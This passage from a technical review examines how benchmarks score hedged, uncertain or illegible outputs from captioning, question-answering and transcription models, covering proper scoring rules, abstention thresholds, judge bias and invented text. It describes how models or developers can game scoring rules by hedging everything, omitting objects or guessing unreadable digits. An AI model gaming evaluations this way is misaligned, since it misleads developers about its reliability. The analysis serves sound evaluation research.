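where $\text{logit}(\mu) = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$, $\sigma$ is its inverse, and $w$ and $b$ come from answers already marked right or wrong. With $w = 1$ and $b = -0.85$, for example, a confidence of 70% becomes 50%. The method then looks up hedges that convey the new confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. Across five models and three sets of text questions, calibration improved by up to 58%.

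Such a correction can't make habitual hedges informative. For model B in the example above, the fitted $w$ would be zero and every statement would be assigned 75%, whatever its original wording. The method can also start from token probabilities or from disagreement between sampled answers, which makes more sense for a model like B.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) instead trains image-caption models with a reward that falls when they hedge too much. A pattern search counts phrases such as "some kind of" and alternatives such as "X or Y". One hedge per 90 words carries no penalty, and each further one multiplies the reward by about 0.905. A 180-word caption with seven hedges has five too many, so it keeps 61% of its reward. This discourages a model from hedging everything, but it penalizes justified hedges beyond the allowance as much as unnecessary ones, because the count ignores whether the hedged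 object is in the image.

### How readers respond

Rathi and colleagues also tested whether people act on these phrases. They showed bilingual speakers hard geography questions with only the beginning of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. The study had 45 participants for each of French, German and Japanese, and everyone did half the task in English.

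On average, participants relied on strongly worded answers 65% of the time. They relied less on hedged answers and most on plain answers with no confidence phrase. That matters for captions, where most false claims are plain statements like "a handbag rests beside him".

The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese answers contain more hedges, but readers discount them, so the extra hedges do little to prevent overreliance.

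To estimate the risk, the researchers multiplied how often people rely on strongly worded answers by how often those answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 0.663 × 0.113, or 7.5%, in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from exam questions, and the calculation assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. The results are therefore better suited to comparing languages than to forecasting.

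None of these participants was looking at an image or relying on a description of one. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of product captions for blind and low-vision people, notes that a caption can mislead them by sounding too sure or by hedging when it is right. The study doesn't establish how they interpret a caption saying that a product "likely is" Diet Coca-Cola, or whether the hedge makes them safer when the missing detail concerns their diet.

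## What score should a hedged statement receive?

When a caption says "there may be a dog" and there is no dog, a scorer has four options. They can ignore the hedged statement, as ALOHa does, or count it as a false claim, as CHAIR does. They can drop the dog from the test as undecidable, as THRONE does when its judges disagree. Or they can decide what probability "there may be" conveys and base the penalty on that. The choice matters because developers use these scores to select and train models, and a model can exploit each rule in a different way.

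### Four rules applied to the same objects

Suppose three models each name the same 100 objects in a set of images. Only 80 of these objects are present, and the images contain no other objects that count toward the score.

- Model A asserts all 100.
- Model B asserts 60, of which 58 are present, and hedges 40, of which 22 are present.
- Model C hedges all 100.

| Rule | Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
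|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore hedges | False claims | 20% | 3.3% | Undefined |
| | Present objects found | 100% | 72.5% | 0% |
| Count hedges as claims | False claims | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| | Present objects found | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drop hedged objects | False claims | 20% | 3.3% | Undefined |
| | Present objects found | 100% | 100% | Undefined |
| Score the probability | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1825 | 0.1195 | 0.25 |

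**Ignoring hedges** rewards model B for hedging most of the objects that were missing. But a model that asserted one obvious object and hedged the other 99 would have a rate of 0%. Model C makes no claims, so its rate is zero divided by zero. Reporting how many of the objects that were present each model found reveals this excessive hedging, but it also treats every hedged object as if the caption had left it out.

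*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy in language models, describes a similar tension. Guessing is the best strategy when the score is the share of all questions answered correctly, while a score based only on attempted questions encourages models to hold back. (The benchmark calls the share of unattempted questions the "hedging rate", although abstention would be a better word for it.)

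**Counting hedges as claims** removes any benefit from hedging. If a developer deleted model B's hedge words, its output would match model A's and its score would stay at 20%.

**Dropping hedged objects** gives the same rate of false claims as ignoring hedges but is more lenient about omissions. The 22 present objects that model B hedged are excluded from the test, so B appears to have found everything. A model could hedge every difficult object and do well on both measures. THRONE's vote makes this harder to exploit, but it favours confusing wording over a clear hedge. Any benchmark that drops objects should publish how many it dropped for each model, here 0, 40 and 100.

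**Scoring the probability** is the only one of the four rules that ranks all three models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability that the wording conveys and what is in the image:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (q_i - y_i)^2$$

where $q_i$ is the probability conveyed for object $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't. The table assumes that an assertion conveys 95% and a hedge 50%. For model B, this gives

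$$\frac{58 \times 0.05^2 + 2 \times 0.95^2 + 40 \times 0.5^2}{100} = 0.1195$$

### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Suppose that a model's own estimate of the chance of a dog is $p$, and that it picks wording that conveys $q$. By its own estimate, the penalty it should expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The wording affects only the first term, which is zero when $q = p$. The model therefore does best by conveying its actual estimate. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper."

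Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between $q$ and $y$ rather than the squared difference, a model that assigned a 60% chance to a dog being present would have an expected penalty of 0.48 for conveying 60% but only 0.40 for conveying certainty. The model would get the lowest expected penalty by asserting the presence of every object that was more likely than not to be there.

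The same formula explains why model C scores worse than model A. Both name objects that are present 80% of the time. Model A conveys 95%, which is 15 points too high, and model C conveys 50%, which is 30 points too low. That result depends on the number assigned to the hedge:

| Probability a hedge conveys | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1825 | 0.1435 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.1825 | 0.1195 | 0.25 |
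| 70% | 0.1825 | 0.1275 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.1825 | 0.1435 | 0.16 |

Model C beats model A if a hedge conveys a probability between 65% and 95%, even though model C's hedges don't distinguish one object from another. Model B's lead is much more robust, because it has the best score of the three for any value between 15% and 95%. Since people disagree about what "may" and "probably" mean, anyone who publishes a Brier score should also publish the numbers behind it and check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable choices.

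A model can still improve a proper score by leaving objects out. If model B deleted its 40 hedges, its Brier score over the remaining 60 objects would improve from 0.1195 to 0.0325. The remedy is to score every model on the same list of objects and assign a probability to those that a caption omits. If that probability is 5%, deleting the hedges would worsen model B's score from 0.1195 to 0.2185. But 5% is another assumption, and it may be too low for small objects that captions often skip.

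Developers can also game a benchmark that assigns each hedging phrase a fixed probability. If the benchmark treats "possibly" as 40%, a developer can train a model to write "possibly" whenever its estimate is about 40%. The model will then score well even if most readers take the word to mean 20%.

### Scoring against a stated threshold

Another approach is to avoid interpreting phrases and ask only whether the model was right to commit itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then costs nothing and may earn a point, so abstaining is never the best choice. They propose putting a confidence threshold $t$ in the prompt and scoring each response as follows:

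- A correct answer earns 1 point.
- Abstaining earns 0.
- A wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, it pays to give it when the expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but that doesn't match its own formula.)

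Here are the average scores per object for the three models if each hedge counts as an abstention:

| Threshold | Penalty | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |

Model A scores highest at a threshold of 0.5 because 55% of the objects that model B hedged were present, so B would have scored higher by asserting them. Above a threshold of 0.55, hedging on those objects scores better than asserting them. Model C has a defined score of zero at every threshold, which is higher than model A's score at 0.9.

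The Brier score turns out to be closely related. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores like this one. To see how this works, use an equivalent version of the rule, in which a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns $t$ and an error earns 0. Treat a statement that conveys $q$ as an answer at every threshold below $q$ and as an abstention at every threshold above it. If the object is absent, answering forgoes the $t$ points that abstaining would have earned. If it is present, abstaining forgoes $1-t$. Doubling these losses and averaging them over all thresholds gives

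$$\int_0^q 2t\,dt = q^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_q^1 2(1-t)\,dt = (1-q)^2$$

If a hedged statement is read as a probability p that an object is present, its Brier penalty is p² when the object is absent and (1 − p)² when it is present. A single threshold makes sense when the harm from a false claim is known, and the Brier score makes sense when captions will serve many purposes in which false claims do different amounts of harm.

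Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using short factual questions. They first had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if its answers were inconsistent. This lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when errors carried a one-point penalty. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would therefore discourage caution by favouring the version that makes more errors.

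Stating the threshold in the prompt made the four models abstain more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Smaller models may not respond to the stated threshold at all. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. In another test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

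In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the larger Gemma 27B did respond to the confidence threshold stated in the prompt, but it gave too little weight to its own confidence. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold. A caption benchmark that states a threshold should test several values and check that the model asserts fewer doubtful objects as the threshold rises, because a high abstention rate at one value could just be a reaction to the prompt's wording.

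Thresholds also don't settle how to score a hedge. Kalai and colleagues call their division of responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining deliberately simple, and say it would be desirable for evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess". With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong "there may be a dog" loses three points if it counts as an answer and none if it counts as an abstention.

### How question-answering graders treat a hedged wrong answer

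The best-known rule for hedged answers comes from SimpleQA, whose 4,326 questions each have a single correct answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had ChatGPT grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their prompt tells it that "incorrect statements that have some hedging" are also incorrect, and gives "it is possible that" as an example of such hedging. It illustrates the grades with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children:

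| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct |
| It may be the case that his child is named James | Incorrect |
| Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect |
| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted |
| I don't know | Not attempted |

SimpleQA counts hedged answers as claims, whether they are right or wrong. If a hedged right answer earned full credit but a hedged wrong one counted as an abstention, a model could avoid the penalty for wrong guesses by putting "possibly" in front of every answer.

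Vague answers are graded more leniently than hedged ones. If the correct number is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the answer. The equivalent in a caption would be "an animal" instead of "possibly a dog".

Wei and colleagues also combine the grades into an F-score:

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

where $c$, $i$ and $n$ are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. They warn that this score encourages a model to guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. The incentive is in fact stronger than that. Let $D$ be the denominator for all the other questions. An attempt at one more question adds 2 to the denominator and, on average, $2p$ to the numerator, while leaving it unattempted adds 1 to the denominator. Guessing therefore pays if

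$$\frac{2c + 2p}{D + 2} > \frac{2c}{D + 1}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{c}{D+1} \approx \frac{F}{2}$$

In the example with 100 objects, if hedges count as unattempted, model A gets 0.80 and model B gets 0.725. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its score. Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers to remove this incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues keep the penalty but also tell the model what it is.

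Other graders vary in how they treat hedges. Tao and colleagues kept SimpleQA's rule when they used GPT-5-mini as the grader. Yeh and colleagues tell their grader to ignore "linguistic cues" and to count even a random guess as an attempt. A grader using the revised prompt in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) can accept a response that mentions several candidate answers. *Cortex* (2026) uses a much shorter prompt with no rule for hedged errors. It assigns the "not attempted" grade to a response that admits ignorance, refuses or is too vague to make a factual claim. A judge following that prompt might grade "it may be James" as either "not attempted" or "incorrect". The same answers could therefore produce different error rates under different graders.

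### The "uncertain" label in radiology

Researchers who train models on radiology reports have had to decide how to treat large numbers of hedged statements. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. A program read the accompanying reports and labelled each of 14 observations, such as pneumonia or a fracture, as positive, negative or uncertain, or left it blank if the report didn't mention it.

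The program looks for some expressions of uncertainty before it looks for negations. Otherwise it would find "exclude pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) inside "cannot exclude pneumothorax" and label the finding negative. It then combines all the mentions in a report. One confident mention makes the label positive, and the label is uncertain only if there are hedged mentions and no confident ones.

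The program had an overall F1 of 0.95 for negations and 0.85 for uncertainty, measured against labels that two radiologists agreed on for 1,000 reports. Its "uncertain" label also covers more than hedges. For example, it includes "heart size is stable", where the radiologist may have no doubts but the reader can't tell whether the heart is enlarged.

How we treat uncertain labels can greatly change the number of positive cases. In the training set, 4,576 studies are labeled positive for pneumonia and 15,658 are labeled uncertain. Counting the uncertain ones as positive would more than quadruple the number of pneumonia cases.

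Irvin and colleagues trained models under five policies and measured how well each model's predictions matched radiologists' readings of 200 studies. The table gives the AUC for the three findings on which the policies differed most.

| Policy for uncertain labels | Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Consolidation (filled air spaces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of training | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
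| Count them as negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Count them as positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Replace them with a model's predicted probability | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Treat "uncertain" as a third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

No policy was best for every finding. Counting uncertain labels as positive gave the best result for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation. This may be because atelectasis was usually present when these radiologists hedged about it, while consolidation usually wasn't. But the test set was small and the confidence intervals overlap, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

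These policies are for training rather than scoring, but they suggest a problem with giving every hedge the same probability. If "possibly a couch" is usually right and "possibly a handbag" is usually wrong, 50% is too low for the couch and too high for the handbag. A scorer with enough labelled captions could check this by calculating how often each kind of hedged object is present.

The radiologists who labelled the 200 test studies could choose "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" or "absent". Irvin and colleagues then merged "uncertain likely" with "present" and "uncertain unlikely" with "absent". This still reduces every case to yes or no, but it reflects which way the radiologist leaned, which a single "uncertain" label does not record.

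Later studies have sometimes made this choice for convenience. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) counted uncertain labels as positive because this best matched how its other datasets were labelled, including a hospital dataset whose labelling did not detect hedges or negations. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) still describes CheXpert's policies as the options for handling uncertain labels.

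Anyone who uses such labels to grade a machine-written report faces the same decision. Suppose the model writes "cannot exclude pneumonia" and the radiologist's report rules it out. The model's statement is a false positive if uncertain labels count as positive, but it agrees with the radiologist's report if they count as negative. Neither score seems right, because the model's report expresses uncertainty about pneumonia and the radiologist's does not.

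### Judges can penalize the hedge itself

A scoring rule also depends on the judge model applying it reliably. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judge models on a benchmark called EMBER. Its question-answering part contains 2,000 answers that people had already marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add an expression of certainty, such as "I am confident that", or of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", and human annotators checked the rewrites. The judge received the question, a reference answer and one version of the response, and decided whether the response was correct.

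Since the factual content stayed the same, the verdict should have stayed the same too. This table shows how often each judge accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones, for answers originally written by GPT-4:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain | Correct answers accepted: hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Wrong answers rejected: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
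| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Four of the five judges became more likely to reject an answer when it contained a hedge, whether the answer was right or wrong. The increase in rejected wrong answers therefore reflects a bias against hedges rather than better judgment. The fifth judge, GPT-4-turbo, became slightly more lenient. Expressions of certainty lowered acceptance of correct answers by at most 4.9 percentage points, a much smaller effect than that of hedges.

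Human judges did not show this bias. On a sample of 100 answers, they were 87.3% accurate with plain answers and 87.0% with hedged ones.

EMBER's other part contains 823 pairs of responses to an instruction, one correct and one incorrect. Llama-3-8B chose the correct response in 77.0% of pairs, but in only 46.8% when the correct response alone contained a hedge. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 93.3% to 88.3%. In a separate comparison with Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of the time with plain responses. After the researchers added hedges to its responses, it won only 22.8% of the time, so a developer who relied on that judge would have picked the weaker model.

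Some of the effect may come from the particular phrases EMBER uses. One example begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives an answer. A judge might reasonably treat that as a refusal, but is less likely to treat a caption containing "possibly a dog" as one. EMBER also covers only English text, and its judges are from 2024 or earlier. The results are a good reason to test a judge on hedged statements before using it, but they don't show how large the bias would be in a current model that grades captions.

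The study tested several ways of prompting the judges, and some reduced the bias without removing it. For captions, it would probably be safer to remove the hedge before the judge checks whether an object is there. One step could record the hedge and reduce "there may be a dog behind the bench" to "dog behind the bench". A judge could then check only the reduced phrase, and a fixed formula could apply the benchmark's scoring rule.

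## How should uncertain readings of a document's text be scored?

Every character in a transcription is a claim about the page. If a model transcribes a smudged amount on an invoice as "€1,250.00", that output is a claim that exactly those digits are printed there. A caption can include the words "possibly €1,250", but in a transcription "possibly" would look like part of the invoice. Leaving the amount out is also misleading, because readers expect a transcription to be complete. *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (2026), which covers a Russian archive, includes only files transcribed in full, since a partial one "reads as a complete text with the middle silently missing". A plain-text transcription can therefore express uncertainty only if its format allows a mark such as "[illegible]", and scoring that penalizes this mark discourages its use.

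### How language knowledge fills gaps

If a smudge hides the digits of an invoice total, the image provides little information about them, but the words "Amount due: €1," that the model has already written still make another digit very likely. *Seeing is Believing?* attributes this partly to training data, which has few labelled examples of damaged documents and is usually built on the assumption that the text is readable.

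A model's knowledge of language can also make it misread legible text. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited photographs of signs so that "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL" and "PULL" became "PULLa". The models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL". The researchers also scored meaningful and meaningless text separately on two existing test sets, and found that models often replaced the meaningless strings with plausible words.

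TextHalu-Bench is a set of 1,730 samples chosen for isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 45.3 and people had 96.8. Some of the samples also have low contrast, unusual fonts or partly hidden letters, so the text's lack of meaning doesn't explain the whole difference, though people could evidently read nearly all of it. Asking a small Qwen model to check its answer against the image raised its score only from 48.3 to 48.5. Blending in a little of the internal state from the layer that attended most to the text raised it to 53.8.

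In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) separated this habit from poor visual recognition by changing about 5% of the characters in 1,455 documents and printing the result clearly. They compared vision-language models with traditional optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which have almost no language knowledge. On English words with scrambled letters, 59% of olmOCR-2-7B's errors restored the normal spelling, compared with 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's and none of those from Gemini-3-Flash or two traditional programs. The Gemini-3-Flash result shows that the habit isn't inevitable in a vision-language model.

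In a separate test with one highlighted word per page, Qwen3-VL-4B restored 4.9% of scrambled words but no random-letter strings, presumably because those left no familiar word to restore. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for Ancient Greek and Arabic books. When characters were altered, all five vision-language models strayed further from the displayed text than the traditional systems did.

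Users sometimes want a guess. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, train a model to use context when it reads blurred text, for devices such as smart glasses. A wrong guess at a shop sign usually does little harm, but someone reading an invoice or a court record needs to know which characters are guesses.

### The smudged invoice

The usual score for a transcription is the character error rate, or CER. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) defines it as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the output into the reference text, divided by the length of the reference:

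$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The word error rate, or WER, applies the same formula to whole words.

Suppose an invoice read "Amount due: €1,480.00" (21 characters including spaces), and a smudge now hides the digits "480". The table compares four ways of transcribing the amount, assuming the model copies the rest of the line correctly.

| Output for the amount | Edits | CER for the line |
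|---|---|---|
| €1,980.00 | 1 | 4.8% |
| €1,250.00 | 2 | 9.5% |
| €1,.00 | 3 | 14.3% |
| €1,[illegible].00 | 11 | 52.4% |

Both invented amounts score better than either output that leaves a gap. An amount that is wrong by €500 scores best because it differs from the original in only one digit.

Any three-digit guess, however wrong, needs at most three edits, so it can never score worse than leaving the digits out. Random digits would need about 2.7 edits on average, since each has a one in ten chance of being right. The word "[illegible]" scores worst because it is long. Replacing it with a single symbol before scoring would reduce it to three edits, the same as leaving the digits out, but still no better than a guess. WER is the same for all four outputs, since each gets one word wrong out of three.

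The result depends on the reference containing digits that nobody can see, which can easily happen if researchers damage or rephotograph a clean page and keep its original text as the reference. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) reports an audit of 1,475 recaptured pages. Two annotators found 83 pages whose text they couldn't reliably check against the transcription. Removing those pages left the same ten models at the top of the ranking, so the effect there was small. A benchmark with more damage could reward guessing much more.

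If the reference has three spaces in place of the hidden digits, three spaces in the output count as no edits and "250" counts as three. This correctly penalizes the guess, but the penalty is tiny when the score covers a whole page. On a page of 2,000 characters, three edits add only 0.15 percentage points to the CER.

### Low error rates in the Uruguayan archive

Gardella and colleagues found that a good average can hide such errors on real pages. They compared 17 systems that run locally, so that no page images had to leave their computers. Four were traditional OCR programs, ten were vision-language models specialised in documents, and three were general vision-language models. These are some of the results:

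| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | General | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Surya-OCR | Specialised | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| DocTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| PP-OCRv5 | Traditional | 8.18% | 10.87% | 22.42% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

Judging by the medians, Qwen makes fewer than a third as many character errors as DocTR on a typical page, but its mean is slightly worse because it fails badly on some pages. The two systems therefore compare very differently depending on which figure is published.

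Gardella and colleagues then read the transcriptions and found four recurring kinds of error:

- **Incomplete transcriptions** skip large parts of a page or collapse into repetition, often after a long row of dots.
- **Spelling corrections** change what the typist wrote. Qwen corrected the misspelt "avejas" but kept the equally wrong "permamentes", so a reader can't even assume that it corrects consistently.
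- **Spurious additions** have no counterpart on the page, like the invented words on unreadable patches and the extra names in lists.
- **Semantic substitutions** replace a person, organisation or country with another, usually where the original is clearly legible.

Incomplete transcriptions generally raise the CER, but the other kinds may barely affect it. For example, changing "Uruguay" to "Paraguay" takes three edits. A 2,000-character page with a CER of 1.72% has about 34 character errors, enough for eleven such swaps.

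The study gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them, so we don't know from it how common they are or whether the model with the lowest CER produces the most invented text. Traditional OCR programs don't solve the problem either, since DocTR kept the typists' misspellings but misread other words. Gardella and colleagues suggest marking names, dates, identifiers and other key facts in the reference and scoring them separately. This would catch a false "Paraguay", but scorers would still need a rule for names that nobody can read.

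### KIE-HVQA scores each damaged character

*Seeing is Believing?* introduced KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of 400 test questions about documents such as identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. Some images come from existing datasets, and others show fictional details on card templates generated by GPT-4o. The researchers located the characters of each answer in the image, then blurred or covered some of them. Several models, including GPT and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judged whether each damaged character was still visible. The paper mentions manual verification but doesn't report how often people agreed with the models' judgments.

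The benchmark treats characters in three ways:

- The model has to copy clear characters.
- It has to identify partly hidden characters as damaged, but still include them in its answer if a person could recognise them.
- It has to replace unrecognisable characters with a space.

In the paper's example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly hidden "e" and an unreadable "ti". The answer should therefore contain "Beau" and "ful" with a gap between them, even though the full word is easy to guess.

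The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote several answers, and training favoured those with a higher reward than the group's average. The reward was

$$r = c_1 s_{\text{unclear}} + c_2 s_{\text{clear}} + c_3 s_{\text{final}}$$

where each $c$ is a weight and each $s$ is one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. The three parts compare the characters the model lists as unclear, those it lists as clear, and its final answer with the reference. If each hidden digit in the invoice becomes one space, a correct gap gives $s_{\text{final}} = 1$, while "€1,250.00" gives 0.67. The reward thus reverses the preference that CER had for the guess.

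The benchmark reports the same kind of similarity, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Qwen, worked examples only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Qwen, with reinforcement learning | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

The paper describes a gain of about 28 points over GPT-4o as a gain in "hallucination-free accuracy". That name is misleading because the figure is based on average similarity, not the share of answers without invented text. The gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro is 23 points.

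Part of the gain may also come from learning the required format. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters than on unclear ones, which is hard to explain as a reading problem. The trained model, by contrast, had practised sorting characters into these groups. The improvement over the original Qwen model is also hard to judge, because the paper reports identical results for Qwen's smallest and largest versions in every column, which looks like a copying error.

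Comparing rewards is more informative, since the models compared had similar training. Rewarding only clear characters gave a score of 44.15 on unclear ones, compared with 61.34 for the full reward. The training also had almost no effect on scores in three standard text-reading tests. So a model can learn to handle damaged characters better without losing its ability to read clean ones, at least when the damage is like that in its training data.

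A space is a poor way to mark a gap, however, because readers can't tell it from an ordinary space between words and software may delete it. Gardella and colleagues, for instance, collapse repeated spaces before scoring a transcription, which would erase the length of a gap.

### Marks and confidence

The instruction for the Tsiolkovsky transcriptions requires the model to put "[?]" by an uncertain reading and a different mark, in Russian, where it can't read a passage at all. The first mark works like a hedge and the second like an abstention. Two marks seem better than one, because an uncertain reading still helps someone searching the archive. But nobody has checked the transcriptions by hand against the scans, so we don't know whether the marks are in the right places.

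Scorers also need to distinguish text reported as unreadable from text given a tentative reading. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts "the name is unreadable" at the lowest level of its scale and a tentative reading two levels higher, as a hallucination driven by inference. That seems too harsh for a transcription that marks an uncertain reading with "[?]". It would be fairer to test the mark like a hedge in a caption, by checking whether marked readings are wrong more often than unmarked ones.

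Allowing models to mark text as unreadable isn't enough, because most of the models compared on the unreadable Uruguayan patch didn't do so. Software that extracts particular fields can instead attach a confidence to each one, so that a person can check the doubtful ones. The score should then treat each field as either right or wrong, because an invoice total with one wrong digit is wrong. The confidences can be scored against these results using the Brier score or a confidence threshold.

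It is hard to get a confidence score that reflects what is on the page and not just how well a word fits the sentence. Gardella and colleagues suggest testing whether the model's token probabilities are lower for invented text, but they haven't tried it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) proposes using probes on the model's hidden states to decide when to abstain.

A model can also have good reason to be confident about text it can't read. If the invoice lists the net amount and the tax, a model can work out the hidden total and be nearly certain of it. That is useful to an accountant, but a faithful transcription should still mark the digits as inferred.

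### Counting invented, omitted and flagged text

A single error rate can't show whether a model invents text or marks too much of it. It is more informative to record what the model did with readable and unreadable text separately:

| Output | Readable on the page | Present but unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correct or misread | Invented |
| Illegibility mark | Needless mark | Correct mark |
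| Nothing | Omission | Unmarked gap |

A lucky guess at unreadable text still counts as invented, because the page gave no support for it. Suppose three models transcribe 100 fields, ten of which are unreadable.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable: correct | 88 | 84 | 0 |
| Readable: misread | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Readable: needlessly marked | 0 | 5 | 90 |
| Unreadable: invented | 10 | 1 | 0 |
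| Unreadable: correctly marked | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Model A scores highest if only correct text earns credit, although it invents ten values. Model C flags all the unreadable fields, but only 10% of the fields it flags are actually unreadable. Model B flags 90% of the unreadable fields, and 64% of its flags are correct. Publishing both percentages along with the number of invented values would show why most people would prefer model B.

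*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this question. It tested four models on 200 handwritten Indian prescriptions, with three runs per image. Annotators labelled each field as clear, partly legible, blurred or not visible. People had recovered a value for every partly legible or blurred field, so a model that leaves one blank is scored as missing it. A model that gives a value for a field the prescription leaves empty is scored as fabricating it.

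| Model | Hard fields attempted | Empty fields left blank | Score on hard fields, blanks count as zero | Score on hard fields attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 77.8% | 92.6% | 49.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 82.9% | 51.0% | 63.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 75.8% | 91.3% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.1% | 79.4% | 46.4% | 57.9% |

The two models that attempted the most hard fields also filled in the most empty ones. Muse Spark 1.2 skipped more hard fields than any other model, so it ranks first if the score ignores skipped fields and third if it counts them. Ignoring them would reward a model for marking readable text as illegible. But RxScribe Bench has no label for illegible writing, so it can penalise excessive caution on hard fields but cannot reward a correct illegibility mark.

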